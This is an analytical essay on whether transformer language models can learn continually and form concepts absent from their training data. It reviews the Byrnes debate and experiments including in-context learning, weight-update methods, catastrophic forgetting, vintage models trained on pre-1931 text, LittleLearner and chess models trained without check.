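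Byrnes answered that information still can't travel from a late layer to an earlier one except through the written token. He treated the textbook and the model's own notes as one "extended textbook", which the model has to understand in a single pass each time it writes a token. If understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices, the layers have to work out these ideas in order. He claimed that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass.

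Another commenter made the same point about the cache. Its richest entries are in the highest layers, and a new token reaches those layers only at the end of its own forward pass.

The 2020 exchange in the comments on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* was about recovering a single idea from notes, while the 2026 version is about recovering a stack of ideas. If each level took 30 layers, as Byrnes imagined in 2020, a 96-layer model could recover three levels, close to the "couple" of steps beyond familiar concepts that he allowed at the time. If each level took only four layers, the model could recover 24 levels, perhaps enough for a first course in linear algebra. Nobody knows how many layers each level takes, and the number probably varies with the concept and the model.

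A writer can reduce the number of levels by explaining an idea directly in familiar terms, but the explanation gets longer. If every definition uses two concepts from the level below, a definition at level $k$ expands into $2^k$ familiar pieces, which is 32 at level 5 and more than a million at level 20. Good analogies can make the explanation shorter than this, which is why some textbooks are easier than others.

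Alex returned to this point in his last reply and suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several, and look for another when one didn't help. He conceded that this might be messy and extremely inefficient, but said that human progress in linear algebra was too. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, because the existing fields still offer plenty of easy improvements.

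A participant who found Byrnes's argument convincing wondered what would happen if the first layer could receive the last layer's output from the previous token. The activations could then build up an understanding over many steps, while the fixed weights supplied only the rule for learning. Latent feedback and looped transformers are steps toward this design. Byrnes agreed that a recurrent network with a huge internal state could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but he strongly doubted that training would ever produce such a network or that it would run with a reasonable amount of compute.

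The steps of the argument are not equally secure:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Within one pass, the number of layers limits the number of dependent steps | Follows from the design |
| A frozen transformer that writes enough text can run any polynomial-time learning algorithm | Proved, given suitable weights |
| Running a large learning algorithm this way would cost far too much | Very plausible if the text records every weight |
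| No shortcut gives the result of millions of updates in a few layers | Plausible for DQN, but unproved, and false for some simpler learners |
| Some concepts need more steps to recover than a pass has layers, however good the notes | Untested |
| A model trained without linear algebra could not learn it from textbooks in its context | Untested |

The literal method, writing one token for each of 1.7 million weights after each of a million updates, would take $1.7 \times 10^{12}$ tokens, or more than 500 years at 100 tokens a second. Byrnes therefore has good reason to say that the theorem about written reasoning has little practical relevance here. But a model might not need to record its learning in that much detail, just as a student doesn't write down the strength of every synapse.

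Simpler learners do have shortcuts. Least-squares regression, for example, has a formula that gives the final answer without gradient steps. The number of steps one algorithm takes therefore doesn't show how many another would need to reach the same result.

### Has a frozen transformer learned to do reinforcement learning?

In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind tried something close to Byrnes's Breakout example, using a method they called algorithm distillation. They recorded reinforcement-learning agents as they improved at many related tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a long stretch of this history. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved at new tasks over successive attempts. The researchers concluded that it had learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

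Byrnes thinks this is misleading, because the new tasks were too simple and too similar to the old ones. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible goal in a small room. A transformer could learn to search until it finds the goal and return there next time. Its scores would rise from one attempt to the next, but it would have learned a strategy for hidden-goal rooms rather than a general way to learn.

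A commenter called glazgogabgolab offered later work as a counterexample. In one experiment, a transformer trained to imitate an agent's learning history improved much faster than the agent did in the published graph. Byrnes pointed out that the transformer had probably also trained on a later part of the history, which the graph didn't show. He compared this to watching a friend take 20 attempts to beat a boss in a video game, then beating it in two by copying the friend's method. The commenter conceded that the graph didn't show what they had thought, but was less sure that the objection explained the results on different tasks.

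Byrnes proposed a better experiment. The researchers would stop recording the teacher well before it reached its best performance, then check whether the transformer went on to outperform everything in the recordings. He found no example of this in the three papers he had read in this area, though that is a small sample.

Another project, OmniRL, trained on many randomly generated tasks and adapted to quite different ones. It didn't beat good conventional agents trained on each task, and it worked only with a finite set of situations and actions, but its ability to adapt was still more general than finding a goal in a room.

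One reader reported a small success with a recurrent LSTM network. It learned to imitate an algorithm called UCB, which chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. After $t$ plays, UCB picks the machine $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the machine's average payout so far and $n_a$ is how often it has been played. The network trained on runs of 50 plays and kept learning sensibly up to play 100. The reader had written the code with an AI model's help and published no formal study, but the result is believable, because UCB needs only totals. A network can add up payouts in any order, as it can add up the turns of a dial. DQN's updates are more like the five-object shuffles, since the effect of each depends on the ones before it.

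So a frozen network can imitate some learning algorithms beyond the length it trained on. The published evidence doesn't show one imitating an algorithm that builds up complex new skills, which is the case Byrnes cares about.

### Is knowledge more useful in the weights?

Byrnes believes that real understanding has to be in the weights. For isolated facts, experiments often suggest otherwise. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model fine-tuned on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry on real facts about a large set of celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could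 name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time.

The same models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote datasets of invented facts, using nonsense words so that pretraining couldn't help, and gave a model the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning. The model usually generalised more flexibly when it learned from context, including on reversals and simple logical deductions. But fine-tuning did better on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge.

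This agrees with Balesni and colleagues' finding that models could combine two invented facts from the same prompt but not two that fine-tuning had stored separately. When all the facts are in the prompt, attention can compare them directly. Fine-tuning on "A is B" mostly makes the model more likely to produce B after A, and nothing in the training requires it to produce A after B.

The model learned better from facts in its context than from fine-tuning, so Lampinen and colleagues had it draw conclusions from the facts in context, then added those conclusions to the training data. This improved fine-tuning.

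These results don't contradict Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra. The invented facts used familiar relations, such as one thing being larger than another, so the model didn't have to learn new concepts that build on one another. But the results show that moving information into the weights is not enough to make it usable. How the training text presents the information matters at least as much as getting it into the weights.

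### Writing a larger textbook

In 2024 Zitong Yang and colleagues automated something like Byrnes's suggestion of fine-tuning a model on twenty specially written paragraphs. Their method, synthetic continued pretraining, started with 265 articles and books totalling about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text and wrote new passages about how they were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every original one.

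The researchers then continued training Llama 3 8B on the new passages and asked it multiple-choice questions about the original texts without letting it see them. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 56%. Training on the original texts alone slightly lowered accuracy. Accuracy kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each further gain required several times as much of it.

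The method therefore gets knowledge from a small library into the weights, but inefficiently, and GPT-4 already understood what it was reading. In a new field, the model writing the paraphrases would have to understand concepts it had met only in its context window. If Byrnes is right, its paraphrases would be as shallow as its understanding, and training on them would store little of value. If Alex is right, even a partial understanding could produce useful text, and the updated model could then reread the textbook and understand more.

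### Changing the weights after release

Several methods let a model update itself when it receives a new document or problem. Most of them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A square $W$ of GPT-3's width has $12{,}288^2$ entries, or about 151 million. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they have fewer than 200,000 entries. The adapter is easy to train and remove, but its small size limits how much it can change the model.

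Test-time training trains a temporary adapter for each problem. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied it to the first version of ARC-AGI. For each puzzle, they held back the answer to one example pair and trained the model to predict it from the others. They repeated this with each pair and with rotated and reflected copies. An 8-billion-weight model reached 53% on the public validation puzzles, and accuracy was up to six times that of the same models without the method. The adapter learned something from three or four examples that the frozen model could not get from reading them. It was then discarded, so nothing carried over to the next puzzle.

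In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, a model writes its own training data. It reads a passage, lists what follows from it, and trains on the list. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to better answers after this training. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage itself, 39.7% after training on lists it wrote before reinforcement learning, and 47.0% after training on lists it wrote afterwards. Lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. A model can thus learn to write better training data for itself, at least from short factual passages.

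Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, skips the gradient steps. A second network reads a document and produces an adapter that stores the document's contents. Another of Byrnes's commenters, mishka, described this as guessing the result of the first few thousand training steps, and thought it weakened the claim that language models are at a disadvantage in continual learning. Byrnes replied that it wasn't continual learning in his sense.

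He has a point, because storing a document is very different from developing a field. The network that writes the adapter also has a limited number of layers, so it may have the same trouble with a difficult textbook as the model. But the adapter changes the weights in the model's early layers, which a written note can't do. Another commenter suggested that much larger adapters, updated repeatedly, might store new abilities, but nobody in the exchange cited a test of this.

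Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes a method that falls between a cache and a weight update. Normally, a model builds its key-value cache by reading the text once. A cartridge is a much smaller cache that a developer trains in advance by gradient descent. The model generates practice conversations about the text, and training adjusts the cartridge until the model's predictions match those it would make with the full text in view. On a test of translating a little-known language using a grammar book, the method extended the usable context from 128,000 to 484,000 tokens.

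Hazy Research mainly wanted to save memory, but the method also bears on Alex's comparison of the cache with the weights. The early layers of an ordinary cache can hold only what those layers of the model have computed. Training a cartridge sends corrections back from the model's output to every layer, so the cartridge's early layers could in principle contain the results of much deeper processing. That would avoid Byrnes's objection, though only by running a learning algorithm. The cartridge is also trained to match the model's own understanding of the text, so it would probably not teach the model much that it couldn't already work out with the text in its context.

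### Forgetting

A weight update can damage what the model already knows. If a small step of size $\eta$ reduces the error on new text, its effect on the error on old text is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Learning the new text lowers the error on the old text when their gradients point in similar directions, and raises it when they point in opposite directions. Ordinary pretraining mixes all subjects together, so each batch of data corrects the damage from the others. A model that trains only on this week's work gets no such correction, and the resulting loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting.

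A model can lose much of its earlier knowledge when it learns new facts. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. It fell by only 11% when the model had memory layers and the researchers updated just the few slots that the new facts activated most. SEAL's performance on earlier passages also declined as the model made more updates.

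Training a model on a single surprising text may cause it to use words from that text in unrelated contexts. The probability the model assigned to those words beforehand helps predict how far this effect will spread, so developers can anticipate and reduce some of the damage.

A general intelligence needs to learn new skills, such as using a client's filing system, without losing old ones, such as French, each time. It doesn't need a perfect memory, since people also forget skills they don't use. Developers can mix old data into the new training, but this takes more computation. They still have to decide which experiences were worth learning from, which is hard because most conversations contain no reliable sign of whether the model did well.

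A July 2026 comparison of ways to keep a trained model learning found that none was best at everything. Models trained to give the answers they would give with the new material in their context accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Compressing the context saved resources but did little to improve the ability to learn new tasks. Online reinforcement learning handled changed facts best but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

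### What developers use now

Most deployed systems keep information outside the weights. Coding agents, for example, read instruction files that record a project's conventions, and some can add to these files. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a long context and good memory files can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Its author expects this approach to be the default without a theoretical breakthrough, but describes the accompanying training scheme as an untested sketch.

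Byrnes compares this to giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up a safety limit for pulsed lasers but wouldn't know what a laser was. Byrnes acknowledges that a language model starts with far more knowledge than this man. Most of what a new employee has to learn is also simpler than lasers, such as who approves invoices, and memory files suit that kind of learning well. They are least likely to work for research, where the notes may concern ideas that nobody has had before.

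*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that no frontier model can learn through its weights in this way, but argues that the ability may be closer than people assume. It suggests that learning from context probably recombines representations the model already has, while weight updates could form new ones. The experiments with invented facts don't test that distinction, because they didn't require a new kind of representation.

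Some developers update their models using data from deployment. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has applied reinforcement learning to its Composer model using data from real coding sessions, with updates as often as every five hours. Data from all users goes into one shared model, and engineers choose the data and the reward. The model makes lasting improvements during deployment, but frequent updates to its coding habits are weak evidence that a model can develop an idea over months.

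Retraining at longer intervals can have a similar effect. One reader argued that ChatGPT, viewed as a single product across its versions, has learned a great deal from the consequences of its actions. Another suggested letting models learn in very long contexts for a few months and then training the next version on the successful results. People do much of the learning in such a process by deciding what went wrong and how to fix it, so its success wouldn't show that the model could learn without them.

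### Which view would success support?

Successful continual learning would support different views depending on how a system achieved it. If a transformer with frozen weights kept improving for months through its own notes and cache, and passed a test like the linear algebra one, Byrnes's claims about context would be wrong. This result would most support the sufficiency view, because the system would use current kinds of architecture and training.

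If an ordinary transformer instead had to update its weights to pass, its layers would still be the same, so the result would refute the claim that the transformer's design prevents lasting learning of new concepts. It would support the addition view, which counts weight updates after training as an addition to today's frozen models. It would also fit Byrnes's March argument. He expects someone to eventually invent real continual learning, and expects it to look like an explicit learning algorithm, with code that changes the weights.

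Byrnes doubts that language models can get new concepts into their own weights without outside help, so he would have to concede something only if the model generated its own lessons. One commenter thought that a recent system for mathematics made this look feasible. Byrnes objected that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. A convincing demonstration would therefore need to work in a field with no automatic checker.

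Some of these successes would also be consistent with Benson-Tilsen's version of the barrier view. He expects more of the current kind of training to yield only partial concepts, so a model that remembered every client's preferences wouldn't count against his view. A model would challenge it by working out a concept missing from its training data, storing it, and using it a month later to form another.

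## Whether transformers can form concepts absent from their training data

In 2020 Byrnes doubted that a transformer could learn or create concepts that people weren't already using. People use "forming a concept" for achievements that differ greatly in difficulty. For example, learning a concept from someone else's explanation is usually much easier than inventing one.

| Achievement | Example |
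|---|---|
| Using a newly defined term | A student reads that a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, and checks that 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14 |
| Combining known concepts | Chester Carlson invented the photocopying process xerography by combining materials that conduct electricity when lit with powder that sticks to charged surfaces |
| Inventing a useful new concept | In 1936 Alan Turing defined a simple imaginary machine that made the vague idea of a mechanical procedure precise |
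| Building further work on it | Turing used his machine to prove that no procedure can solve certain problems, and later theorists used it to define classes such as $\mathsf{P}$ |

Current models can use newly defined terms. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models the rules of invented languages, set them tasks based on those rules, and checked whether the models could have memorised the answers. The researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 typical strings from the prompts and answers, and the matches appeared to come from unrelated contexts. They also tried to predict the next word of 12 prompts from matching word sequences in the corpora, and only one prediction was right. Neither check can rule out that a model had seen similar rules, but together they make direct recall an unlikely explanation. However, the rules of an invented language can still be made of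 familiar parts, such as word order and word endings.

### Where combining ends and inventing begins

Some people doubt that inventing a concept is very different from combining old ones. In a discussion with Benson-Tilsen, one participant argued that creativity is mostly combination, and that very clever people have better building blocks and search through them more efficiently.

Benson-Tilsen pointed out that new definitions are easy to generate. A short program could take a list of properties from topology, a branch of mathematics, and print every definition of the form "a space where every subset with property P also has property Q". A list of 100 properties would give 9,900 definitions in which P and Q differ. He guessed that some would be both new and useful, but the program would have no way to identify them. He would be much more impressed if a model had been the first to find one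 of the standard mathematical notions of curvature.

He had also suggested an experiment with angular momentum, a measure of rotation that physicists write as

$$\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{p}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is an object's position relative to a fixed point, $\mathbf{p}$ is its momentum, and $\times$ is the cross product, a way of multiplying two vectors. A developer would remove everything about angular momentum from the training data, then give the model some examples and time to think. Benson-Tilsen said at first that correct answers would be surprising and impressive.

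Another participant later predicted that a reasoning model would notice $\mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{p}$ turning up in several problems. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wouldn't be very surprised by this, and that his test was less clear than he had thought. Physicists had studied angular momentum in detail before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, so a model that already knows the cross product has an advantage they lacked. Whoever chooses problems that all depend on the same hidden quantity has also done part of the discovery for the model.

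### The trouble with asking a modern model

Historical discoveries are obvious test cases, but modern models' training data includes accounts of them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion weights five pairs of rival explanations and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the existing theory. Three pairs came from the history of science, including Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's theory of the aether, and the researchers invented the other two. The model was right 87% of the time when the questions used the real names and 48% of the time when they used neutral ones. Guessing would score 50%.

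Memory can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the two invented pairs, which had no history to remember. Meaningful names must have helped in some other way. The model was also right about relativity every time, even without names, because it could recognise the formula. The percentages are rough, since there were only five pairs, each repeated about 12 times, but the experiment is a good warning against treating a retold discovery as a new one.

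### Models that stop at a certain year

Training a model only on old text should avoid this problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes a similar test with special relativity and a 1905 cut-off. It predicts that language models would struggle because they recombine what they have read, while Einstein had to abandon the existing ideas of space and time.

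The second test would be harder to mark than it looks. Lorentz had already published much of the mathematics in 1904, including the factor

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $v$ is an object's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. He explained it as an effect of motion through the aether. Einstein derived it from assumptions about space and time that made the aether unnecessary. A model could therefore write down the right formula by copying Lorentz, so the examiner would have to judge whether its explanation was new.

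Several teams have trained "vintage" models of this kind. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest they knew of. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained another, TypewriterLM. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) used a much smaller model trained on texts that placed the Earth at the centre of the universe.

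| Model | Training text | Weights | Task | Result | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English from before 1931, 260 billion tokens | 13 billion | Write programs in Python, after seeing examples | Only one-line programs and small changes to the examples | High, since it knows about some later events |
| TypewriterLM | English from 1700 to 1913, 54 billion tokens | 7.24 billion | Predict descriptions of historical events | Later events surprised it more | Lower, but scanned books can contain modern notes |
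| Earth-centred model | About 30 million tokens | 110 million | Discuss astronomy | Occasional statements that the Earth moves, without a coherent argument | General text may mention a moving Earth |

The Python test comes closest to requiring an unfamiliar idea, because nobody had built a modern digital computer by 1930. In talkie's best example, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function, and did so by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. It had to understand that decoding reverses encoding, but ciphers and subtraction were both familiar in 1930, so this is a small case of combining known concepts.

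Levine and colleagues gave each model 100 attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they slowly improved with scale.

Talkie's failures provide little evidence about transformers in general, because the model is weak in other ways too. On ARC-Challenge, the school science test, where guessing scores about 25%, Luo and colleagues measured 35.6% for talkie and 27.9% for TypewriterLM. A modern model with only 4 billion weights, which nobody would expect to discover relativity, scored 51.6%. Part of talkie's weakness comes from scanning errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

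A success would also be hard to trust, because modern information can leak into a model's training. Talkie picked up information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. It was also trained to chat with help from two modern Claude models, one of which graded its answers. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed TypewriterLM's training answers to contain only words from the historical source, apart from a short list of common function words. The standard version of GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights, includes some text from after 1900, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. That could spoil a test on relativity, so the developer also made a version from pre-1900 text alone.

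Even a model with no leaks wouldn't have the outlook of a scientist working in the cut-off year. The essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current president, but has also named Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. If talkie mixes scientific periods in the same way, it may confuse the problems physicists had solved by 1930 with those that still bothered them.

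*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests avoiding the leaks by building artificial worlds with hidden laws and asking a system to find them. The orbit experiments by Vafa and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues were simple versions of this, although they tested for a law physicists already know. The paper adds that if AI systems could find laws in artificial worlds but made no comparable advances in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test.

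### Withholding a subject instead of a period

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) used a school curriculum as the cut-off. They filtered web text down to 88 billion tokens suitable for American elementary schools, leaving out concepts, facts and vocabulary taught after Grade 5, when pupils are about 11. They trained a transformer with 5 billion weights on this text. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum mechanics, the model said it was a cat with two faces.

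The filter worked well. The researchers tested it on 6,000 more advanced passages, and only three of those it let through contained a concept from beyond Grade 5. A separate search of the training text for 126 advanced terms found matches in 0.09% of passages.

The researchers trained models of three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 5 billion weights, and tested them on school mathematics. The larger models did better on problems from Grades 6 and 7, which overlap with elementary arithmetic. On Grade 8 problems, all three scored at the bottom of the scale. Even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the largest solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as a model of the same design trained on unfiltered text. Reinforcement learning improved it only slightly on advanced problems, even when the practice questions included some advanced material. Examples in the prompt did not extend its abilities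 beyond the curriculum.

LittleLearner is the closest anyone has come to Byrnes's linear algebra experiment, and it failed in the way he would expect. But the filter removed complicated sentences and difficult reasoning as well as concepts, so the model may have been unable to follow a hard explanation of any kind. A schoolchild also gets months of lessons and practice in algebra, which a few examples in a prompt can't replace. A stronger test would remove one subject from a frontier model's training data and keep the rest.

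Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, removed much narrower skills from the training data. In one experiment, they trained small chess models on games in which nobody gave check, then tested them on positions where a king was under attack. Each test used a pair of positions and the same two moves, with only the first move legal in one position and only the second legal in the other, so a model that ignored the board could not get both right. The smallest model preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs and a larger one in 78%, compared with 93–97% for models trained on ordinary games.

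The models had therefore learned a good deal about check without seeing an example. But their training games contained indirect evidence, because no player in them moved the king onto an attacked square, which the rules forbid. The models did something closer to working out an unstated rule from its effects than to inventing a concept.

In the main chess experiments, the text included replies to check, but training did not reward the model for predicting them. When training began to reward these predictions, the most advanced versions of the models needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed to reach the same level, or 3.1–7.5% including the steps that restarted the training procedure. Models that had learned more from everything else needed less data to learn the missing skill.

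To test whether the models would learn any new rule quickly, Marosi and Antal made an arbitrary rule by shuffling the labels of the correct moves. The real and shuffled rules were equally hard for new models to learn. Models already trained on chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the shuffled rule as the real one, so they learned faster when the new rule fitted their earlier training.

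But the learning was narrow. A small model practised 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block with another piece. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions with knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where the only legal reply was to block. A beginner who is told that the king must not remain under attack can apply the rule to both cases. The model had only examples, and it learned to respond to knight checks without learning the general rule.

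### The discoveries of 2026

The models in these experiments are far weaker than the frontier systems of 2026. Those systems were trained on almost everything written, so no experiment on them can show which concepts they would have formed without seeing them in the training data. Their results on previously unsolved problems are indirect evidence about whether they can form new concepts, because the answers can't have been in the training data.

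Benchmark results don't help much in deciding whether transformers can form concepts absent from their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers, so a near-perfect score requires great skill with existing mathematics but no concept that mathematicians lack.

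The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are more relevant. An unreleased model wrote them all, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions are useful or that the formal statement is the one mathematicians cared about.

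OpenAI's claim in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was based on the same model's work. If the claim is correct, it is a major achievement under any of the three views of transformers. But a correct proof could be a very long combination of known techniques, or it could depend on a new idea that mathematicians can use elsewhere. Only a close reading by specialists can determine which.

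In the discussion of his March 2026 argument, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite impressive achievements, had not produced useful new conceptual frames. His summary was second-hand and probably predates the autumn's results. One participant in the exchange with Benson-Tilsen proposed a clearer standard, under which a model's concept would count if more than 10% of people in a field used it or if it appeared in a widely cited paper. Whatever their quality, the manuscripts came out too recently to meet that standard by December.

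In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. But according to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, people supplied at least some of the important ideas, and it is hard to say how much the model added. A newly discovered enzyme also isn't necessarily a new concept, since biologists may be able to explain it with chemistry they already know.

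Benson-Tilsen has since changed his view slightly. He now finds it plausible that models will form some new concepts in a limited way, perhaps where feedback comes quickly. He would still be surprised if they produced large numbers of concepts as interesting and useful as those people create.

### How often does anyone need a new concept?

Even if transformers can't invent concepts, they might be able to do most intellectual work. One participant in that exchange had once considered slow concept learning a big obstacle to AGI but had changed their mind. They argued that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, and that people take weeks or months to absorb one fully. A system that used existing concepts skilfully could therefore accomplish a great deal, and might even be able to improve itself. If it needed a new concept, it could try out many candidates in simulations, discard those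 that didn't match reality, and retrain itself on the rest.

This argument is persuasive for a lot of work. An accountant, translator or general practitioner can have a long career without inventing a concept that others adopt. Developers can also retrain their models on new ideas that people publish. Inventing concepts may therefore matter little under an economic definition of general intelligence, or one based on performance across common tasks.

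Benson-Tilsen disputed the premise that current models use existing concepts skilfully. The argument also counts only concepts that are new to the world. People create many smaller ones for local use. A programmer, for example, may invent a way to divide up a large program and then write thousands of lines that depend on it, and everyone who works on the program has to understand that division. Most of these local concepts probably combine familiar ones, so models may handle them well. But they are common enough that an employer would notice if a model couldn't handle them.

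The argument is weakest when "general intelligence" means the ability to do what the best scientists do. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in 2025 that breakthroughs need someone who notices and questions what everyone else has missed, rather than an "A+ student" who can answer every question. He therefore wants tests of whether a model can challenge what it learned in training. Most human scientists wouldn't meet this standard either, but humanity as a whole does. Byrnes's thought experiment about a datacentre sealed for a century tests the same collective ability.

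Work that needs many new ideas in sequence is harder still, because each idea has to be good enough to support the next. A system that formed each concept correctly 99% of the time and never revised any would have about a 0.7% chance of getting through the 500 insights behind Byrnes's imaginary gadget. People make more mistakes than this, but they can return to an idea that isn't working and replace it. A system would also need to notice bad concepts, possibly long after adopting them.

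### How Byrnes's two doubts have held up

Byrnes's doubt that a model could learn a concept from one explanation in its training data still seems right for ordinary training. Models usually need many mentions to store even an arbitrary fact, and the chess model practised thousands of replies without learning the general rule. However, Marosi and Antal's results suggest that models need fewer mentions as they learn more about everything else. Developers can also turn one explanation into hundreds of paraphrases and exercises, as Zitong Yang and colleagues did with their small library. For a concept that fits well with existing knowledge, the problem now looks more like a practical difficulty than a permanent barrier.

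Byrnes did accept from the start that a model could respond quickly to an explanation in the prompt, and the invented languages confirm this for simple rules. LittleLearner's failure is consistent with his view that learning from context can take a model only a few steps beyond what it learned in training, but LittleLearner is too small to show how many steps a frontier system could take.

His doubt that transformers can invent new concepts remains largely untested. The vintage models and LittleLearner were too weak for their failures to be strong evidence for his view. The results from OpenAI's unreleased model make it harder to claim that transformers only repeat what people have written, but they don't yet include a clear case of a new concept that specialists have adopted. If a definition from one of those manuscripts helped mathematicians solve problems it wasn't written for, that would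 be strong evidence against him. The evidence would be stronger still if the model itself built a series of further concepts on that definition.
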